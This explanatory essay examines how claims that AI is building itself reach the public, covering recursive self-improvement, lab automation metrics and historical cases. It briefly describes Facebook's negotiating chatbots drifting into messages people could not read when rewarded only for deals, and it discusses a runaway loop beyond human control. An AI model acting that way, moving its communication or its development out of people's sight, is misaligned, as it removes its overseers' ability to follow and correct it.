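# How the public comes to believe that AI is building itself, and why AI progress is hard to communicate

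## What it means to say that AI is building itself

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their existing AI systems to help make new ones. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and making a new one takes many people months of work. Engineers write and repair the software that runs the training, researchers think of changes and test them in smaller experiments, and data centres supply the computing power, or compute. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of this work. Since then, frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have given a growing part of it to the models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

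The public mostly hears about this change through the phrase "AI is building itself" or similar headlines, such as ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). The laboratories use similar words. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes the company as saying that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". A non-specialist, someone who neither builds nor studies AI, could read that sentence in at least four ways, with very different implications. Whether a reader's reaction counts as alarm (more concern than the evidence supports) or complacency (less) depends on which of the four is true and on whose estimate of the evidence one accepts.

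### Four meanings

In its weakest sense, "AI is building itself" means that people use software to make software. Programmers have long used old compilers to produce new ones, and engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that almost any technology in human history qualifies if it only has to contribute to its own improvement.

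A more substantial meaning is that AI writes code that people request and check. An engineer describes a bug or a missing feature, the model writes the code, and the engineer reviews it and either accepts it or sends it back.

An even stronger claim is that AI carries out whole research tasks under human direction. A researcher chooses a question, and an agent (a model set up to run programs and act on the results over many steps) designs the experiments, runs them and reports the findings. The researcher then judges the answer.

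In its strongest sense, the claim that AI is building itself means recursive self-improvement. In this loop, AI systems work out what to try, then build and train better successors, which do the same, with little or no human direction. Anything short of that is AI-assisted development, in which people set the goals, use existing AI systems to help build new ones, and check the results.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. The word "itself" suggests a program rewriting itself, which would be inaccurate even for a loop without people. The paper also distinguishes a growing AI share of the labour from a sustained loop, because the first does not demonstrate the second. Much of the public's confusion, and occasionally that of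 specialists, comes from treating the two as the same. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers have used "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

### Good's argument and its assumption

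The reason anyone worries about the loop goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper he asked what would follow if people built an "ultraintelligent machine", one that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument takes a few steps:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
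3. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
4. There would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in capability that some expect if recursive self-improvement sustains itself. (Economists sometimes use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.)

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". He shows that each machine could improve on the last, but to conclude that the improvements come faster and faster, he must also assume that each gain makes the next one easier. The opposite is at least as familiar from the history of research, where people find the easy improvements early and later ones take more work. A machine twice as good at research might still make slower progress if the remaining problems were four times as hard.

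Cunningham and colleagues turn this assumption into a condition that one could in principle measure. They use $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, so if $A$ triples, a laboratory can reach the same capability with a third of the compute. The condition concerns the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when $A$ is 1% higher and the number of researchers and amount of compute stay fixed. Economists call this percentage an elasticity. If it is above 1, progress speeds up with no extra people or chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, doubling $A$ raises the flow of new improvements only 1.4 times, so the growth rate of $A$ falls to about 70% of what it was and keeps falling towards zero. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same doubling raises the growth rate to about 1.4 times what it was. In traditional industries from agriculture to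 semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers.

AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable models (call capability $C$), and more capable models help find better algorithms. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

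where the first term is the ordinary effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is the strength of the route through AI: how much capability speeds up discovery, multiplied by how much discovery raises capability. If either link is weak, the product is small.

This condition doesn't require people to have left the process. The sum could pass 1 while researchers still chose every project, and it could stay below 1 in a laboratory with no human staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, arguing that it missed the possibility that research speeds up a great deal before full automation. How much of the work people still do is therefore a separate question from whether each round of improvement strengthens the next. Nearly all of the laboratories' best-known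 figures concern the first question.

### How much of the work AI does

The change is clearest in code. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Merging code means adding a finished change to the shared software that everyone works from. The figure covers only production software. The Decoder used "over 90%" in its headline, which matches Anthropic leaders' estimate for all code, including throwaway scripts.

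The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the research it does. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Engineers still direct and review the work, and human review has become a new bottleneck. So the 80% figure shows only that AI writes a great deal of code that people request and check.

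The most striking example of AI carrying out a whole research task is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The problem also had a numerical score, which much research lacks, and this suits agents unusually well because they can try something, check the score and try again.

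In September 2026, Anthropic released an index meant to measure how far it has automated its own research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the name for AL4 and has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means that a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached AL5, which would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself.

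The 26% warrants some caution. Anthropic drew it from internal records such as Slack messages, and its post on the index notes that its own models made the ratings. Nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise. If the same model rated every month by the same standard, leniency would distort the level more than the trend, so the steep rise is probably real even if the 26% is wrong. The starting point is also slightly uncertain. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives it as 1% in March.

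OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Another figure in the document should temper this claim, since more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI notes that more complex tasks need more steering. The count also leaves out attempts whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could not determine.

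OpenAI's other headline number is 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains that this number adds up the hours agents ran and doesn't measure what a person would have achieved in that time. It therefore includes time agents spend on dead ends, and is easy to misread as three extra researchers per employee.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's best-known version uses a rate of 50%, so a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

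The work left to people is mostly choosing the direction of research. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. Anthropic also finds large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. It offers some evidence that the gap is closing, though that evidence needs careful reading. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and that from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

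Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic puts this in a footnote, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the 64% without it, as a case of the model beating humans at research decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models improved, but it isn't evidence of who would run a research programme better.

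### Whether the gains feed on themselves

None of these figures measures how fast research is moving, which is what Good's argument depends on. Research can speed up much less than coding does. If writing code takes up 40% of a project and an agent does it in a tenth of the time, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the whole project runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain why its own reviewers have become a bottleneck.

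Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed are more modest than the share of its code written by AI would suggest. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and METR's review notes that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites the company's latest risk report as of August, in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it believed the pace had not yet doubled. This is the company's most telling statement about its pace, partly because a company raising money on its technology has little reason to understate the gain.

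AI development becomes a self-sustaining loop of acceleration only if each new model speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Even a laboratory that doubles its research speed has sped up only once if it then stays at that speed.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to check this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of capability into one scale. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, based on estimates of how quickly algorithms have improved, how quickly research inputs have grown and how capability rises with compute. Claude Opus 4.8 stands 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when the evidence for any productivity gain was still inconclusive. If one accepts the staff's fourfold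 gain in full, it comes to about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced a gain of about nine times.

So the loop falls short even with an input that the authors consider very likely too generous. If the real gain over those 16 points was a doubling, in line with the August risk report, the same calculation gives about 4% per point.

This estimate is only weak evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They have almost no direct evidence on the most important quantity, the response of research to capability. The 9% is also an average over a period in which that response was probably rising, so it could have crossed the threshold recently even though the average is below it. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the response would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold, while a twofold gain over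 the same points would give 9%, which is below it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic's argument for expecting one is that big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude, it says, now does this kind of work well. On this view, it matters less than it seems that only people set the direction, because each person can steer far more work. Some outside evidence suggests that the laboratories find agents valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But that figure measures only how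 OpenAI allocates compute, and OpenAI did not give the starting level.

The main objection is that research needs more than thought. Agents can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each one has to run on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Useful data may also run short. Some improvements have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic is at 50% of its possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. For these reasons, the economists expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements that are easy to check and progress then depends on slower ones.

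One of Anthropic's tests looks much like that. It asks each new model to make a small training program run faster, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The improvement is very large, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

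Outsiders cannot determine how far AI is building itself, because AI companies hold the necessary data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how much automation really happens. It proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may therefore be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

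Forecasts reflect the same uncertainty. In a METR study of August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert put it at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of prediction) at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because the first is about speed and the second is about autonomy.

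As of October 2026, the evidence supports the claim that AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, if "direction" includes frequent rescue. The laboratories' claim to that much is credible, though it rests largely on their own measurements. They have published no evidence of a loop that runs without people, and Anthropic's own index puts the share of such work at zero. It is harder to judge whether there is a loop that still includes people but in which each gain helps produce the next, a possibility that the popular sentence leaves out. The best available estimate is that this has not begun, but the margin is small enough that one or two better measurements could erase it.

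## Earlier reports of machines that make themselves

The idea that machines make themselves is much older than computers. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, a future British prime minister, published the novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator calls it "the mystery of mysteries" to see "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century writing on machine evolution, explains that the idea had begun to seem less far-fetched by then. Since then, newspapers have reported several times that a machine could reproduce, teach or design itself. Most of these reports were based on real work, but their errors were usually about how much of it people had done.

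### Butler's evolving machines

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote one of the first extended arguments on the subject. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, and in June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of living things, all descended from the lever. The watch, for example, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Darwin's theory needs something that determines which variants survive, and for machines Butler says this is usefulness. People build more of the machines that serve them well, improve them, and stop building the rest. Because machines improve far faster than animals and engineers keep adding "self-regulating,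 self-acting power", he concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

But in Butler's letter people still make the machines, breeding them much as he bred sheep. He writes that machines will always need us to deliver their young, feed them and repair them, and he expects them to treat us kindly for that reason. A few lines later he allows that machines may develop reproductive organs, but only because people would like them to. He worries mainly that people will keep improving machines, because each improvement is worth having, until they can't live without them. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

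It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it, and in 1865 he published another letter that described machines as extensions of the human body instead of rivals. The best version of his argument is in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he points out that machines help to make almost all other machines, and that nobody says flowers lack a reproductive system just because bees help them reproduce. He is right that a machine needn't copy itself unaided to be part of something that reproduces. But this only establishes that people and machines together can reproduce machines, which nobody disputes, and it leaves open who steers the process.

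### The Navy's perceptron

By 1958 the claim had moved from satire to the news. On 7 July the Office of Naval Research, which funded science for the US Navy, held a press conference in Washington about a learning machine called the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had designed it. The next day the New York Times printed a news agency report of the event. According to its first sentence, the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

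The demonstration was much more modest. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM 704, a room-sized general-purpose computer. The computer received cards with a square on either the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it could tell the two kinds apart. In another article, on 13 July, the Times reported an experiment with 97 correct answers in 100 trials. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* gives the article's headline as "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

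In a perceptron, light sensors connect, largely at random, to a layer of "association units", which send signals to a response unit that answers 1 or 0. Suppose the experimenter shows the machine a square and forces the answer 1. Under a simple learning rule, the active units that feed the answer 1 then gain strength and send stronger signals next time. A new square activates many of the same units, so the machine is more likely to answer 1. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time about a figure it had already seen and 85% of the time about a new one.

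The word "itself" was partly accurate, because the machine adjusted the strength of its own connections and nobody had to write a rule for telling a square from a circle. But it could not build another perceptron or improve its own design.

The source of the talk of reproduction is harder to establish. The Times attributed the expectation to the Navy, but the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) opened its July issue with a long item on the perceptron that mentions neither reproduction nor consciousness, and Rosenblatt's article doesn't mention them either. The most likely source is a remark Rosenblatt made to reporters. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as claiming that one could build "brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line" and would be conscious of their existence. *The machine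 that learned too early* (2026) includes the qualification "in principle", which Popular Science leaves out. If Rosenblatt did say "in principle", the Times turned a remark about what was possible in theory into something the Navy expected of this machine.

The newspapers were not the only ones to exaggerate. The Navy's newsletter claimed that the simulations had "in each case" shown a capability of "spontaneously 'teaching itself'". According to Rosenblatt's article, though, the type of perceptron he had tested could not form meaningful classes by itself, and if left alone it ended up giving the same answer to everything. He had a proof that a modified version, in which the strength of the units decays over time, would sort its surroundings into classes without help. But he reported no simulation results for that version, only that a program to investigate it was running. The newsletter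 and the article share whole paragraphs, so the newsletter's text probably came from Rosenblatt's laboratory. Rosenblatt also wrote in the article that we are "about to witness the birth" of a machine with human qualities, though he warned readers not to expect practical applications soon.

Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, blamed the popular press, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited an Oklahoma newspaper's headline about a Frankenstein monster designed by the Navy, and insisted that the perceptron was first of all a model of the brain. His complaint is only partly fair, because he had himself promised the birth of a machine, and the Navy had reasons to welcome attention. Marshall Yovits, who managed the perceptron's funding there, later said that a government organisation needs press releases to keep public support.

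### Google's AutoML

In May 2017 Google announced a system that came closer to the literal claim, because it used one neural network to design others. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The perceptron was an early example. Until then, engineers had designed most networks by hand. Le and Zoph (2017) explained in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* that this takes experts a long time because a typical network with ten layers can have about ten billion candidate designs.

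Google called its approach AutoML. It works in a cycle:

1. People decide which parts and settings a network may have.
2. A network called the controller produces a string of settings. An example in the slides of Le, in *Neural Architecture Search*, specifies 24 filters (small pattern detectors) that are 5 units wide and 3 high.
3. A program builds the network that the string describes, trains it, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training.
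4. The controller receives the accuracy as a reward, and becomes more likely to propose designs like those that scored well.

After thousands of rounds, the controller mostly proposes good designs. In Synced's *AI Interview* (2018), Quoc Le, one of the researchers, describes the task as simple trial and error.

AutoML's early results matched human designs only on small academic datasets, as *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges. To handle larger datasets, the researchers had the controller design only a building block, or cell, by searching on a small dataset. They then stacked copies of the best cells in an arrangement they had fixed themselves. The resulting network, NASNet, correctly classified 82.7% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 1.2 percentage points more than the best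 published human design. Google's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) compares this kind of restriction to ruling out houses with a wall above the roof, and says that by fixing the large-scale structure "we can help the algorithm out".

Little of this reached the headlines. In November the New York Times ran *Building A.I. That Can Build A.I.*, and in December ScienceAlert published *Google's AI Built Its Own AI That Outperforms Any Made by Humans*. The Independent wrote that Google's AI had created its own "child". The word came from Le and Zoph, who call each candidate network a "child" model. Specialists understand it as a label for a network whose settings came from the controller, but a non-specialist could easily take it to mean that the AI had reproduced.

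NASNet was a better classifier of objects in photographs, but it could not design networks. The controller got better at proposing image classifiers during the search without ever producing a better controller. Good's argument about machines that design better machines therefore does not apply here, because it requires the new machine to be a better designer.

The researchers made their corrections in technical posts that newspaper readers were unlikely to find. Google also had little commercial reason to object to the headlines. Synced reports that the research contributed to Cloud AutoML, a set of tools the company offered to developers.

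### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

A month after Google's announcement, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). They wanted a chatbot that could bargain in English. Two agents had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each was given its own values for the items but not the other's, so a good deal depended on finding out which items were valuable to the other agent. The researchers first trained the chatbot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it obtained.

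In this second stage, the reward depended only on the deal, so nothing in it kept the messages in normal English. When both copies kept learning from each other, their sentences degenerated into repetitions such as "to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine Fast Company that an agent might say a word five times to ask for five items. His example explains how such repetition could carry meaning, but it isn't evidence that it did. The researchers stopped the drift by letting only one agent learn while the other remained a fixed imitation of a human negotiator. Facebook's announcement in June mentioned both the drift and the solution.

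The story grew over the following weeks. In July, Fast Company ran the headline *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?*, and by the end of the month the Independent had published *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language*. In a Facebook post, Batra called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that researchers had for decades studied agents that invent their own codes, and that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. If it were, he argued, researchers would be shutting down an AI every time they stopped a running program.

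The Independent's headline was partly defensible, because the agents' messages had drifted away from English and the researchers had stopped using the set-up that caused it. They stopped because they wanted a chatbot that could bargain with people, which is impossible if people can't understand it. A reader of the headline would assume instead that they had lost control of the system and shut it down. The 1958 and AutoML reports had mostly left people out of the story, whereas this one included the researchers but portrayed them as frightened and trying to contain the system.

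### Does technology create itself?

Careless reporting explains part of this pattern, but the belief that technology develops by itself has also had serious defenders, including the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose 1954 book appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean every method that people have refined for efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once one method is measurably more efficient than the others, people adopt it without really making a choice. He also argued that technique augments itself, because each advance makes further advances possible in other fields, and thousands of people contribute small improvements without any of them directing the whole.

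The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the subject in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but he was more interested in why people feel that technology is out of control. Large technical systems need certain conditions to work, as cars need roads, fuel and traffic law. Once a society has built such a system, people adjust their goals to suit it, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". This can happen without machines having a will. He read *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who makes something powerful and then refuses to look after it. On this view, the loss of control is real, but people caused it through neglect and could do something about it.

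The economist W. Brian Arthur made the most literal claim in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), which argues that technology creates itself out of itself. He meant that every new technology combines existing ones, as the jet engine combines compressors, turbines and combustion chambers. Each new technology can then become part of later ones, so the number of possible combinations keeps growing. Arthur said explicitly that people do the combining, and compared technology to a coral reef, which many small organisms build.

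Some evidence supports this view. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often at nearly the same time. If the parts are available and several people are about to combine them, it matters less which of them succeeds.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak also tested the idea in a simulation in 2006. Their program combined simple logic circuits at random and kept those that met an item on a list of needs. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including one that added eight-bit numbers. But when they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear. Nobody designed the circuits, but the program could produce the complicated ones only because Arthur and Polak had written a list that rewarded the intermediate steps.

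Many historians and sociologists object to this way of talking. They use the term "technological determinism" for the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The historian Leo Marx argued that when writers make "technology" the subject of the sentence, they hide the people and institutions that make the decisions. The historian David Noble gave a detailed example in *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of automatic machine tools in the United States after the Second World War. Companies could have recorded a skilled machinist's movements and had the machines repeat them. Instead, the industry adopted numerical control, in which staff away from the shop floor write the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control away from machinists. The Air Force also influenced the outcome, because it paid for much of the development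 and wanted complicated aircraft parts that suited numerical control. Its role still supports the objection, since the Air Force was also making a choice.

AutoML fits Arthur's theory very well. The controller combined parts that people had already invented, and nobody at Google chose the particular cell that became NASNet. AutoML also fits Ellul's point about automatic choice, because once accuracy was the score, the best-scoring design won. However, people had chosen the score, and a different score would have produced a different network. Google's researchers showed this in 2018 with MnasNet, when they included speed on a mobile phone in the reward. The search found a network 2.3 times as fast as a NASNet model and slightly more accurate.

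The Facebook case supports the critics more strongly. The strange messages resulted from a reward that ignored English, and the messages stayed closer to English once the researchers changed the set-up. Winner could correctly reply that nobody intended the strange messages. But his argument is about large systems that many people depend on, and nobody depended on a pair of chatbots dividing hats and balls. That a few researchers could fix the problem by editing their experiment is little evidence about whether people could as easily change a technology that a whole economy uses.

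Arthur's theory correctly describes how a design can emerge that nobody chose in detail, and the critics are right that people decided what counted as a good design. The stories seem natural partly because "AI designed it" is a reasonable description when no engineer chose the details of a network, and it is easy to go from there to "AI is making itself". The critics' objection would be much weaker if AI systems also set the goals, but in both 2017 cases people had set them.

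## How a laboratory's claim becomes a headline

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and doing other work on a computer. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), called it the company's "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The sentence soon reached readers in several countries, in versions ranging from "helped build itself" to "created itself", and the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reused it in an essay for the public. OpenAI published its evidence the same day as the announcement, so anyone can compare each version with what the company reported.

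### What OpenAI reported

The next sentence of the announcement specifies that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Debugging training means finding out why the process that produces the model is going wrong. Deployment means making the finished model available to customers and keeping it running. Neither task involves deciding what kind of model to build.

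Further down, OpenAI describes the work in more detail. Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, propose fixes and build applications that showed how the new model behaved differently from older ones. Engineers used it to find faults in the harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. During the launch it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell. One researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count things like clarifying questions, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report.

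In nearly all these examples, an employee had a problem and the model did much of the work of solving it. This is AI-assisted development, though the assistance was substantial, since the model sometimes chose the method.

The word "itself" also blurs the distinction between earlier and later versions. OpenAI explains later in the announcement that earlier versions helped improve the training and support the deployment of later ones, which is closer to using an old tool to make a new one than to a program rewriting itself. OpenAI adds that the recent improvements build on research projects that took months or years.

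A system card is a laboratory's report on a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out on the same day and covers the company's own threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets the "High" level at the performance of a good mid-career research engineer, and it ruled out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level.

The conclusion rests on two evaluations. In the first, the model gets an earlier version of a large internal OpenAI codebase and a description of a change that somebody later made, and has to make that change. Hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The second evaluation uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model has to find the cause of each problem from the code, logs and experimental data. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than its predecessor on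 this evaluation.

On OpenAI's own tests of research engineering, the first model that was "instrumental in creating itself" was no better than the one before it. The two documents are consistent, because a tool can be very useful without being able to replace an engineer. The new model also scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (77.3% against 64.0%), which tests work at a computer's command line, a skill needed for debugging a training run. But the results suggest that "first" describes a change in how OpenAI's staff worked at least as much as an improvement in what the model could do.

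The announcement omits the self-improvement result. It discusses OpenAI's risk thresholds only for cybersecurity, where the company treated the model as "High" because it could not rule out that level.

### How the sentence changed

Several English-language outlets chose wording slightly weaker than OpenAI's. "Instrumental in" became "helped" in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* and in Kundu's *GPT 5.3 Codex, OpenAI's new agentic coding model, helped create itself*, written for the technology site TechSpot. Waters kept the claim out of the headline of *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex Wants to be More than a Coding Copilot*, a column for software developers, but used "the model helped make itself" as a subheading. In *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, written for Futurism, Landymore used quotation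 marks to distance the headline from the claim.

Punto Informatico's headline, *GPT‑5.3-Codex è il modello AI che ha addestrato se stesso* ("GPT‑5.3-Codex is the AI model that trained itself"), exaggerated OpenAI's claim. A model that helps to repair a training run has not trained itself. To do that, it would have to provide the examples it learned from, or at least decide what counted as a good answer, and OpenAI did not claim that the model had done either.

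The Hans India's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex, a Self-Improving AI* presents an episode in the model's development as a permanent property of the model. A customer could reasonably expect a "self-improving AI" to get better by itself after purchase.

The articles below these headlines were mostly more accurate:

| Version | Who acted | On which tasks | What people still did | What the article added |
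|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Codex team, using early versions | Debugging training, managing deployment, diagnosing tests | Posed most of the problems and used the results | |
| The Decoder | The team | All three | Used the model as a tool | Nothing |
| Landymore | The Codex team | All three | The coding, with help on "some of their tasks" | The singularity, which he dismisses |
| Waters | The Codex team | All three | Supervised, and now have to check faster work | The suggestion that OpenAI was simply using its own product |
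| Kundu | "Early versions", with no person mentioned | All three | Not mentioned for these tasks | "Fully self-generating AI" and fears of job losses |
| The Hans India | The Codex team, in a quotation | All three | Engineering work, which early versions supported | "A step toward increasingly autonomous AI development" |
| Punto Informatico | The team, using an earlier version | Debugging, diagnosis and testing, but not deployment | Gave "human support" of an unspecified kind | The claim that AI is perfecting itself |

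Kundu's account removes people from the story with small changes in wording. OpenAI wrote that the team used early versions of the model, while Kundu wrote that early versions "were used". OpenAI also had the model build two video games as a demonstration. Kundu reports that the team sent follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug", but in the next sentence he writes that the model finished the games "without human intervention".

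The self-improvement threshold is missing from the coverage. The Decoder reported the cybersecurity rating and noted that it was a precaution, but left out the self-improvement result from the same system card. Landymore and Waters both doubted that the model showed real recursion, but neither cited their best evidence, which was OpenAI's own finding in the system card that the model had not reached the threshold. Reporters probably missed this result because they cover product launches from the announcement, and it was deep in a long technical document.

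Landymore asked whether AI had reached the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer follow or control them. He answered "Not quite". The opening of Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's GPT 5.3 Codex created itself according to Sam Altman* (2026) is nearly the same as his article, but it follows an introduction that describes AI as close to continuous self-improvement. The text keeps the words "supposedly" and "instrumental", but the headline drops both and attributes the claim to OpenAI's chief executive. Fanatical Futurist is a small blog, so this example is evidence of how easily a sceptical report can be reused under a credulous headline, not of what most readers saw.

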